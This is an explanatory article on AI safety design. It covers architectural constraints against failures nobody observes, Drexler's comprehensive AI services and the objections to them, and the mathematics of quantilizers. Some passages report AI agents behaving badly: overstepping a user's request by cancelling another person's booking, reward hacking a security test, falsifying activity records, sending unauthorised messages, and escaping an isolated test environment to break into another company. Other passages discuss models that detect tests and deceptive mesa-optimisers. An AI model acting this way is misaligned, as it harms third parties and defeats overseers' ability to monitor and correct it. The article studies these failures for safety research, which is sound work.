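# Architectural constraints in AI safety: excluding failures that cannot be observed, and the capability cost

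## What it means to exclude a failure by design

In AI safety, an architectural constraint is a limit that comes from how engineers structure or train a system, and that holds whether or not anyone notices an attempt to breach it. For example, a program on a computer with no network connection cannot send a file over the internet, even if nobody is watching. Much of the safety work on current AI models instead relies on people noticing when a model does something bad and training it not to do that. Because this approach depends on people seeing the failure, architectural constraints matter most for failures that nobody would see.

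The idea is older than modern AI. Safety engineers distinguish between controlling a hazard and leaving it out, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) applied this distinction to machine learning in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. In their example, an airship full of hydrogen can carry equipment that stops the gas from igniting, but filling the airship with helium makes that equipment unnecessary because helium does not burn. Engineers call the choice of helium inherently safe design. Its drawback is that helium lifts slightly less. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a review of what the AI field can learn from research on industrial and other disasters, criticizes AI development for giving too little attention to safety at the design level.

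### Optimisers, agents and rewards

An optimiser is a process that searches among options for the one that scores highest on some measure. For example, a route planner might compare thousands of routes and return the fastest. A bottle cap keeps water in very well but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching beforehand. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the bottle cap to show that whether something is an optimiser depends on what happens inside it rather than on its behaviour.

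Training a neural network is also optimisation. An algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights step by step to raise a score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that a person, a program or another model assigns to the system's actions.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue, which the man had not asked it to do. He told the agent to reverse it at once, but the agent could not restore the booking.

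Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward as written while doing something the designers did not want. In security tests that OpenAI ran in 2026, agents had to break into software and bring back a secret code as proof. According to Lu and Bengio, the agents found a way to calculate the code without breaking in. The automated grader checked only whether the code was correct, so this was enough to pass.

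An inner optimiser is an optimiser that arises inside a trained network and may have a different aim from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues, who call it a mesa-optimiser, offer evolution as a loose analogy. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but the brains it produced make their own plans, including plans to have no children. They also describe a maze in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things behave identically in training and earn the same reward. Their behaviour differs only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

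A capable inner optimiser might even behave well during training because it has worked out that bad behaviour would get it modified. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that developers could prevent this by making training look exactly like real use, because the system could behave well until an event that no test can stage, such as the appearance of the factors of a very large number. They called this part of their analysis speculative. They also suggested avoiding the problem by preventing inner optimisers from arising.

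### Why detection fails when the failure is hidden

An unobservable failure is one that the overseer (whoever or whatever supplies the reward) cannot tell from good behaviour with the information available at the time. For example, a rater with no medical training might give full marks to a confident but wrong diagnosis. Expertise helps only up to a point. In 2016, top players mistook one of the Go program AlphaGo's moves against Lee Sedol for a blunder, and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that the move could be trusted because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy may be brilliant or may be exploiting an error in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

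The usual remedy for reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues call "patching", is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour. An invented example shows how this fails. Suppose training can arrive at any of 1,000 strategies for a task. Ten of them are bad, and the overseer can recognise nine of the ten. The best honest strategy earns a reward of 80. The bad strategies all earn more, because cheating is easier than doing the task, and the one the overseer cannot recognise earns the highest reward, 90.

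The overseer now cuts the reward of the nine recognised strategies to zero. Of the 991 strategies that keep their reward, one is bad. A random draw would pick it about once in a thousand times, but training moves towards the highest score, which belongs to the bad strategy. If training searches well, it ends there every time, and the overseer sees only an excellent result. An overseer who could recognise 99 out of 100 bad strategies would be no better off if the hundredth had the top score.

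The example depends on the hidden strategy outscoring the best honest one. If it scored 70, training would not select it. There is some reason to expect a high score, though, because a strategy that fools the overseer gets the marks for good work without doing the work.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a related result in a simple economic model. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation measures only some of them. Let *w* be the true value of a quality to the designer, *r* the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ (between 0 and 1) the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aim, drives the agent. The agent then behaves as if a measured quality were worth λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)*w*. In an example with two equally valuable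 qualities, ten units of effort, λ = 1/2, *r* = *w*, and quality that grows with the square root of effort, the ideal is five units on each. If the evaluation measures only one, the agent puts eight units into it and two into the other.

Wang and Huang also argue that tools widen the gap. Each pair of tools can add a quality worth checking, such as whether the output of one is valid input for the other. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the share of qualities measured shrinks towards zero unless evaluation effort grows about as fast as the number of pairs. The proof concerns neglect, which is milder than sabotage, and assumes that the evaluation has some influence on the agent. Still, it explains why patches tend to move the problem elsewhere, because new measurements leave other qualities unmeasured.

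Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that detection can also get worse when developers use a monitor's output as a training signal. Such training favours any behaviour the monitor doesn't flag, including bad behaviour it misses. The size of the effect depends on how strongly developers optimise against the monitor. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) estimates that the effect is minor when developers only look at monitoring results while choosing between versions of a model.

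Tests before release have a similar weakness. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says that confidence in a system rests heavily on searching for dangerous behaviour and not finding it, which is weak evidence if the system can tell a test from real use. Some systems can now make this distinction. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, a testing organisation. The model's output mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo did not regard the results as reliable evidence of alignment.

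The OpenAI incident is a milder case of failed detection, in which the evidence was visible. Lu and Bengio report that an OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages between agents in late May 2026 but did not understand them, and a broad investigation began only on 19 July. By then, agents had worked out how to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

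### Removing the means or the incentive

David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, described the alternative on the podcast AXRP (2025) as the question of how to "prevent bad behavior in AI systems, even if we don't notice it". There are two ways to do this, and the 1,000 strategies can illustrate both.

Suppose all ten bad strategies involve editing the file that holds the test results. If an engineer makes the file read-only, none of them is possible any more, including the one that nobody would have recognised as bad. The change also rules out any honest strategies that edited the file for good reasons. If there were 40 of these, including the one worth 80, training would produce an honest strategy worth 76 instead.

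Alternatively, the engineer can leave the file writable and base the reward on something the file cannot affect. The ten strategies are still possible, but training gives the system no incentive to use them, because editing the file no longer increases the reward. This is a weaker protection than a read-only file, because a system might still edit the file for a reason unrelated to the reward.

To explain the difference between detection and exclusion, Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Research on better oversight tries to widen the beam, while exclusion keeps the agent within the current beam.

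Exclusion, unlike detection, requires the engineer to know beforehand what the bad strategies have in common. If a strategy the engineer did not foresee works by persuading the person who reads the file, making the file read-only does not prevent it, whereas an alert overseer might still catch it. Casper and colleagues also judge that methods for making a system "safe by design", in the sense of quantified or proved safety properties, are not yet practical for frontier systems. Lu and Bengio want to combine exclusion and detection, with constraints in the model and the software around it, as well as monitoring.

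### Where a constraint can sit

"Architectural" has a broad meaning here, and takes in constraints on training as well as on the finished system. Some writers draw the line more tightly. In *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for securing AI agents, architectural enforcement means structural properties that hold whatever state the reasoning component is in, and training on human feedback falls outside it, as something that improves a model's judgement without limiting its actions. The broad meaning is useful because the same aim, excluding a failure without having to spot it, turns up in quite different parts of a system:

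- The decision rule, which turns scores into a choice. A system can take the first option that is good enough and stop there, so that it never reaches the extreme options at the top of the list.
- The training signal. Developers can decide which consequences of an action count towards the reward, and leave out those that would make a trick worthwhile.
- The network itself. Its layout determines how much computation can happen out of sight, and a layout with fewer connections may be one that people can read.
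- The flow of data. An agent can be free to summarise an e-mail from a stranger while the surrounding program prevents the text of that e-mail from deciding which tool the agent uses next.
- The division of work among systems. The design in *Parallax* separates the component that reasons about actions from the component that carries them out, and puts an independent checker between them.

A constraint has to be part of what produces the behaviour. Varshney and Alemzadeh make this point about interpretable models. A model whose actual decision rule is readable can count as inherently safe design, because people can find a harmful pattern in the rule and remove it. An explanation added afterwards to an unreadable model does not count, because it is not the rule that makes the predictions.

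### The capability cost, and four questions

Capability cost is what a constrained system loses in performance, compute, speed or range of tasks compared with an unconstrained one. In the invented example, it is the drop from 80 to 76. It is also called the alignment tax or the safety tax, and Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate it with an extreme case. AI systems at the level of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build only such systems is hopeless, because the benefits of going further are so large that many developers would ignore it. A high tax is therefore itself a safety problem. Low-tax methods do not easily solve it, because those that Dung and Mai compared share almost all their failure modes with one another.

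How much a user loses from an architectural constraint depends on what they need. Casper and colleagues describe risk as rising with autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in its one domain but is neither autonomous nor general. A biologist who wants a protein structure loses nothing from these limits, while somebody who wants a general assistant would lose nearly everything.

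The capability lost to an architectural constraint shows up in ordinary performance tests, but the benefit may not show up in any test, since Farquhar and colleagues propose giving up observed performance for properties that may be unobservable. The case for a constraint therefore depends heavily on arguments about how it works, and four questions help to test those arguments. OpenAI's security tests can serve as a trial case, with details from Lu and Bengio.

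1. Which failure does the design exclude? OpenAI ran the agents in an isolated environment, which was supposed to keep them away from computers outside the test.
2. Under what assumptions? The environment had an opening, a service called Artifactory that fetched software packages from the internet. The isolation held only if agents could use the service for nothing else.
3. At what cost? Isolated agents cannot show everything they are able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests, in order to measure their maximum capabilities.
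4. How could the failure come back? Agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a separate set of tests, on models from Anthropic, it took no flaw of that sort: a configuration error had left the machines online, while the instructions told the agents that they had no internet access.

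## Drexler's AI services: many bounded systems in place of one agent

OpenAI's test environment was a barrier around agents that already had broad abilities. Eric Drexler, a researcher with a background in nanotechnology, has questioned whether people need such agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that a large collection of limited systems, which he called comprehensive AI services, could do everything people hope to get from one highly capable agent.

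### General ability from limited systems

A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation system receives a text, produces a translation and stops. It may need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it needs no goal beyond translating that text. The design therefore limits the system's goals without limiting its knowledge. Peter McCluskey (2022), in *Agenty AGI How Tempting*, similarly describes software as more like an agent when its goals cover many domains and long periods.

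A collection of narrow services can take on any task, even though no single service can. Rohin Shah's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a summary of Drexler's report, explains that creating a new service is itself a task, so there can be a service for that too. When a request arrives that no existing service can handle, this development service trains a new system or combines several old ones.

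Drexler expected AI research to be automated in the same piecemeal way. Research consists of many separate jobs, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and laying out chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. In 2019, software was already searching for better network designs within limits that people had defined. As software takes over more of these jobs, progress could speed up enormously. In Drexler's version of this acceleration, development services build other systems, which developers can test before release and which need not keep learning once in use. Many earlier discussions assumed instead that the acceleration would come from one machine repeatedly improving itself.

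### What the bounds exclude

Drexler mainly wants to exclude a failure that starts with an open-ended goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to maximise the company's share price indefinitely. The agent then has a reason to keep itself running, acquire money and computing power, and stop people from changing its goal, because these help with almost any long-term aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called them convergent instrumental goals. An agent that pursued them might hide its intentions while it was still weak, so its overseers would see only good behaviour.

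Drexler's design removes a service's incentive to pursue instrumental goals such as staying in operation. A service that must finish a translation in two seconds on a fixed computing budget would not translate any better by staying in operation until next week. Drexler argues that pursuing instrumental goals would even make the service worse, because it would use resources the translation needs.

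For a similar reason, he disputes the common view that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. When developers select systems for both quality and efficiency, a system that spends effort on unrelated planning is at a disadvantage, so stronger selection removes more of that planning. Shah compares this to designing vehicles, where optimising for speed produces a racing car and optimising for passenger capacity produces a bus, but neither produces a vehicle that is good at everything.

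This argument covers planning that takes effort without raising the score, but not a trick that raises the score within the time allowed. In the earlier example with 1,000 strategies, harder selection would favour the hidden bad one. Shah mentioned the same exception, saying that a service may still pursue an instrumental goal if doing so helps before time runs out. He also still worried about inner optimisers, whose aims could extend beyond the task even if training rewarded only the task.

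Besides incentives, Drexler relies on limits that developers can set from outside a service, without understanding how its network works. They choose what information it receives, how large it is, whether it remembers anything between jobs, and which other services it can call. A system that has never received information about its overseers has little basis for deceiving them.

Drexler took this idea furthest in a scenario where developers are about to create a powerful system that they cannot trust. They could go back to saved copies of its harmless predecessors and rerun development as a competition to produce the most compact "learning kernel", a program that knows almost nothing but can learn many skills from data. Each kernel must be able to produce systems for translation, robot control, theorem proving and other test tasks, and every extra bit of length counts against it. Facts about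 geography or human psychology add length and are unnecessary at this stage, so competition should strip them out, along with anything that a harmful plan would require, without anyone having to find the harmful content first. Drexler offered the scheme as an example, without an experiment. The kernel would still need later data about the world before it could do most useful work, and this data would need its own controls.

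### A bridge in stages

Engineering design is a hard case for the proposal because a good design system must talk to people, understand the physical world and make plans, and those abilities would also make an agent dangerous. Drexler proposes dividing the work among bounded systems. The example below, in which a town wants a bridge, combines the design process in Drexler's report with the roles in his later open agency model.

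1. Specifying. A conversational system talks with the town's engineers and turns their wishes into loads, spans, a cost limit and a completion date. The engineers correct the result.
2. Proposing. Several systems produce designs, simulate them and discard most of them. Their job ends when they hand in the rest.
3. Criticising. Other systems look for flaws. One simulates floods, another checks the cost estimates, and another predicts what residents will object to.
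4. Choosing. The council sees the surviving designs with their costs and risks, and picks one or sends them all back.
5. Executing. Separate systems order steel, schedule crews and control machinery, each with its own budget and deadline.
6. Checking. Monitoring systems report to the council, which can change the plan.

No system in this sequence has the job of getting the bridge open. An agent with that job might have a reason to hide a crack from the inspectors or pressure a council member who wanted a delay. Neither would help the system that orders steel do its job. Drexler adds that human engineers already divide their work in much the same way. Putting all the steps inside one opaque system would hide them, but they would all still be necessary.

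The proposing systems could still try to manipulate the council. Drexler's remedy is to reward a proposal for how well it would work if adopted, regardless of whether the council adopts it. Suppose design A would be worth 100 to the town and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while design B would be worth only 70 but has a slick presentation that raises its chance to 90%. If the reward is the expected value to the town, A gets 50 and B gets 63, so training favours B. If the reward is the value of the design once built, A gets 100 and B gets 70, and the slick presentation adds nothing. Training then gives the systems no incentive to manipulate the council, even in ways it would never notice. However, somebody has to estimate each design's value, and a system might get a higher reward by fooling the estimator. Drexler also expected competition for customers to pressure developers to sell appealing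 advice anyway.

Proposers and critics might also collude. Drexler considers this unlikely if the systems differ in training and knowledge, compete with one another and keep no memory of earlier rounds, because a critic that succeeds by finding faults gains nothing by hiding one. But he notes an argument that highly capable agents with the same knowledge and objectives would in effect be one agent, which would make their checks on each other worthless. Using copies of one model in all six roles could come close to this.

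### From narrow systems to narrow roles

Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single large language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. His open agency model adapts to this by dividing the work into roles without specifying what fills them, so one large general model could fill any or all of them.

In this scheme, people give the model a goal as a prompt, and it answers with a range of plans, most of which are discarded. People who change their minds write a new prompt, and the model has no long-standing goal to defend against them. Plans also have to exist as text or in some other form that the next component can use, which gives people a chance to read them, and a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler has in mind projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He sees no need for the scheme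 in board games or driving, where a single agent may be efficient and harmless.

The change weakens one part of the original protection. A system that has only learned to translate cannot take over a steel order, but a general model assigned to translate may well be able to, and only its instructions, permissions and budget prevent it from doing so. These limits hold only if the program around the model enforces them.

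Drexler revisited the 2019 report in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. He judged that his picture of how people would develop and organise AI still fitted well, although the technology had moved far from anything he had anticipated. The report had argued that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services. Language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, by combining broad abilities in a single system, and he thought general agents might be closer than he had believed. He was also uneasy about how readily a language model can play a character, including one that plans to conquer the world. But the models had learned an enormous amount from predicting text, without acting in the world, which supported his view that learning and acting can be separate.

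Drexler's more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, on his site AI Prospects, draws together two years of articles. It describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct, and compares a well-designed AI system to the organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which nobody understood everything and no single agent was in control. Planning, choosing, executing and assessing stay separate, and people make the choices. Drexler argues that this structure can make the system trustworthy even if no single component is, so developers could use very capable models for safety work before they know how to align them.

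In the essay, Drexler concedes that a system with a persistent, unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself, but he argues that such goals result from design choices and that high capability does not require them. Animals evolved to survive, whereas developers select models for task performance. He lists reward hacking and deceptive alignment (a system behaving well only because it is in training) among the remaining risks, but thinks engineering and governance can address them. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to these articles, finds that he leaves some important questions underexplored, including when people might still want agents.

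### Whether agents outcompete tools

The dispute about that question predates Drexler's report. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of a "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion involving GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky. In Karnofsky's account, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it and explains it to a person. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

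Gwern argues that tools will lose on speed. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the machine and one for a person to approve the result. Removing the person makes the job about 11% faster. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, its part takes 0.09 hours and the whole job takes 1.09. Removing the person now makes the job twelve times faster. Keeping a person in the process therefore becomes a larger disadvantage as machines get faster, even if the person works at the same speed.

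Human involvement may also stop improving results. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that acting improves learning. A program that can choose which data to study, or which experiment to run next, usually needs less data than one that cannot. Similarly, a medical trial that researchers analyse as the results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that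 the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it covers performance, not safety.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool AI may come to recommend that it act as an agent. Suppose somebody asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they own. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most useful one, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the work. Drexler's way of rewarding advice does not prevent this, because a plan that gives the AI more freedom scores higher if it really would work better, even without any manipulation.

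Part of Gwern's argument does not apply to Drexler's design, which allows bounded agents to act, for example by controlling a crane or running an experiment. Drexler also accepts that people will let AI make decisions that depend on speed, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives driverless vehicles as another example, since they must avoid accidents with no time to consult anyone. The remaining question is whether competition also pushes people to let AI make strategic decisions.

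Drexler thinks it mostly does not. Strategy depends more on quality than on speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a list of excellent options. People can also approve a fast response in advance. American planners, for example, spent decades working out a nuclear strategy that would take effect within minutes. For a real surprise, he suggests that a leader could scan a list of options and quickly choose one by instinct. This last suggestion is the weakest, because a leader who has no time to examine the plans provides very little oversight. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo raises a related problem. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's advice, the company has no further reason to employ the executive, and it may give the whole system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be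 dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

### Integrated training against assembled parts

Ngo's central objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and writing kept changing that impression. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. He does not object to parts as such, but he argues that people are not clever enough to design the best parts and connections between them, so a system that learns its own internal structure will outperform one whose structure people can follow.

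Shah drew the same lesson from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, single networks trained from input to output had outperformed systems assembled from stages that engineers designed. He expected services to arrive first because structured approaches need less computing power, but he expected integrated systems to replace them as compute and data grew.

Drexler replied to Shah by e-mail that the apparent advantage of a general agent is an illusion, and that the agent looks simpler and more flexible only because its mechanisms are hidden. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats general ability as a single ingredient, but it doesn't address Ngo's point about whether engineers or training will find better mechanisms. Language models are evidence for Ngo and Shah's view on that question, as Drexler partly conceded in 2023.

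A commenter on Shah's post proposed keeping the services separate but letting them send error signals to one another during training. For example, a language service could improve by learning from the mistakes of the translation and spelling services that use it. Shah answered that this would make the information passing between them harder for people to read. The services would perform better but be less transparent, and transparency was the reason for separating them.

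A system could lose its readable parts and still have bounded goals. Shah treats the two separately, and he thought it reasonable to expect that an opaque system trained on bounded tasks would not look for long-term plans. He and Drexler disagreed much more about whether systems would keep their readable parts.

Somebody or something also has to coordinate the services. Ngo argues that a service that combines others for arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complex plans to completion. A coordinator with its own goal could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a division can compete.

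Wei Dai, who also commented on Shah's post, argued that someone could create the same danger more directly by connecting a service that makes plans to one that executes them, and connecting both to the internet. He also doubted that a bound on the planner would make its plans safe. A planner that finishes its work in an hour could still produce a plan for curing cancer that involves human extinction. Shah replied that people could at least inspect such a plan, and that nobody would have trained the combined system as a whole towards one long-term goal. Dai's point was that someone in a hurry would skip the inspection. The bridge example has the same weakness, because the council's vote is a link between two systems and is easy to remove.

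### The forecast in 2026

AI work in 2026 is organised much as Drexler pictured in several ways. Complex jobs often involve many model instances with different assignments, and the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats large collectives of agents as one of four possible paths from human-level AI to superintelligence. The report also describes a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, for example by creating better training data for the next generation of models. This loop doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself, as Drexler predicted.

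Many of the most impressive results also came from tasks with a definite end. Genewein and colleagues' examples include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. None of these tasks required an AI with an open-ended goal.

General-purpose models now fill most of the roles that Drexler expected specialised systems to fill. He was also wrong to expect little demand for general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are trying to make their models more agentic because this makes business sense and users want it. The stages have merged too. In another of Genewein and colleagues' examples, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, confirmed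 them and drafted the repairs, all autonomously. In the bridge project, the equivalent would be AI doing the proposing, the criticising and part of the executing with no council in between.

Drexler reads the record more favourably. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that systems with multiple components have become dominant, and that "agentic" products organise work on tasks without pursuing goals of their own. But his safety argument depends on the limits between components, so the number of components is weak evidence for it. In the OpenAI tests that Lu and Bengio describe, many agents with bounded assignments still sent each other unauthorised messages and broke into another company's computers. These tests do not refute the full design, because the limits on the agents' resources and communication had failed. They suggest that most of the protection comes from enforcing those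 limits, and that giving a capable agent a bounded task adds less than Drexler hoped.

Competition has so far discouraged developers from keeping people between the stages, much as Gwern expected. It has done less to discourage the division into roles, which is easy to keep when copies of one model can fill them all. No one knows how much capability a fully separated system would give up, because the two sides have relied on arguments and examples rather than directly comparing the two designs with the same underlying models.

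Drexler's 2019 report says that general agents will probably arrive unless people actively prevent them, and that no sharp line separates a safe service from an unsafe agent. He hoped that highly capable services would come first and give people time to use them to build defences. Dai asked why there would be any interval if anyone could assemble an agent from the services as soon as they existed. With general-purpose models the interval has been short, because the same model can provide the service and run the agent.

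## Quantilizers: limiting how hard a system optimises

Drexler's design limits a service's task, resources and permissions. Within those limits, training still favours whatever scores highest, including tricks that work within the time allowed. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself. Her design, the quantilizer, chooses at random among the better options instead of taking the best one.

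### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives every available action a probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's proposal, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

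Suppose a company wants fewer customer complaints. Its staff would send an apology 60% of the time, offer a refund 30%, repair the fault in the product 9.9% and take the complaints form offline 0.1%. An AI ranks these actions by how much it estimates each would cut complaints: taking the form offline, repairing the fault, offering a refund, then apologising. A maximiser would take the form offline every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses only from the top-ranked tenth of what the staff would do, which consists of taking the form offline and repairing the fault. It therefore repairs the fault 99% of the time and takes the form offline 1% of the time.

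With *q* = 1 the system copies the base. As *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser, but only over actions that the base sometimes takes. MIRI presents the design as a formal version of satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough. Researchers also use the terms mild or soft optimisation for designs that deliberately stop short of the best option.

### Why the highest score attracts errors

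In the earlier example with 1,000 strategies, training ended at the one bad strategy that the overseer could not recognise, because that strategy had the highest score. This can happen even when a measure is accurate on average. If a clerk types one of 10,000 exam marks as 590 instead of 59, the average changes by only about 0.05, but the wrong student will have the highest recorded mark.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect depends critically on how often very large errors occur. An extreme score mostly reflects real quality if such errors are rare enough, but if they are more common, it is more likely to come from an error, and pursuing it can make the real result worse.

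*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's choices between answers. It treats this reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that people happened to favour. In one example, training lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability well.

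### The bound on hidden costs

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base, and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add to one. Since the rest had a total probability of *q*, the scaling factor is 1/*q*, and no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

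*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost and the sum on the right is the base's, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the base's.

The derivation uses no information about what the cost is, so it holds even for harms that nobody has thought of or that no overseer would recognise. This makes the method relevant to unobservable failures. The designer only needs grounds for believing that the base rarely causes serious harm.

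For example, if the base takes a catastrophic action once in a million times and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer takes one at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if the catastrophic actions all rank in the top 1%. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the quantilizer's chance of at least one catastrophe could be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, compared with 0.1% for the base. To reduce the quantilizer's chance to about 1%, the designer would need a base ten times safer or a *q* of 0.1.

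Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better trade-off, and Carey (2019) restates the argument in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If a rule makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base does, all of the hidden cost might lie in that action, and the guarantee would then fail. Among rules within this limit, the quantilizer has the highest estimated utility because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

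### One choice or many

The 9.5% figure assumes that each decision carries its own separate risk. The bound is much weaker if harm comes from a combination of steps. When a quantilizer chooses separately at each of *T* steps, each step can multiply the probability by up to 1/*q*, so a sequence can become up to (1/*q*)^*T* times as likely as under the base distribution.

Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and a person who reaches any one of them would take it 1% of the time. The base then completes the plan once in a million times. If each step is also the highest-scoring action at its point, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that chooses one step at a time will always complete the plan, even though people almost never would.

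Drawing a whole plan at once restores the limit of one in 10,000. But the designer then needs a trustworthy distribution over whole plans, and the system must compare long plans before it knows how their first steps will turn out. A plan can include instructions for different circumstances, which makes it a policy. Vanessa Kosoy worked on quantilizing policies in 2018. MONA instead handles multi-step plans by removing the training reward for setting up later steps.

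Quantilizers are also less useful when actions must be coordinated. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the value of a move depends on earlier and later moves. For example, a system that draws a new action every morning might start building a bridge on Monday and a tunnel on Tuesday. Several quantilizers working together have the same problem, because their separate draws may not fit together. They also create a safety problem, because a harmful plan can be divided among them in steps that look ordinary.

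### What caution costs

A larger *q* strengthens the guarantee but makes the system less capable. In the invented example below, the base has an average score of 50 and an average hidden cost of 0.1. The guaranteed value is the quantilizer's average score minus the largest hidden cost that the bound allows.

| *q* | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
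| 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 1 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.001 | 85 | 100 | −15 |

The best guarantee comes from *q* = 0.01. If the base's hidden cost were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the guarantee at 0.01 would fall to 60 and *q* = 0.1 would be better, at 68. The right setting therefore depends on the hidden cost, which nobody can measure directly when the failure is unobservable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, but also raises the risk until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The average score in the table likewise improves in every row.

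The limit on rare actions applies to good ones too. If people would come up with a particular cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10 million. Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that a system that returns a single sample of human behaviour is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base.

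Quantilizers can also require a lot of computation. A simple way to approximate one with *q* = 0.01 is to draw 100 actions from the base and return the best. A rare catastrophic action can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so this method makes it at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base. But the system has to produce and score 100 candidates for each action it uses. Jermyn measured the gain in bits, where one bit means halving the set of options. A hundred samples give about 6.6 bits, and a million give only about 20. He doubted that this could compete with training a larger model for longer. A reader replied that developers might avoid repeating the computation by training a second model on the selected outputs.

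### Whether the base is safe

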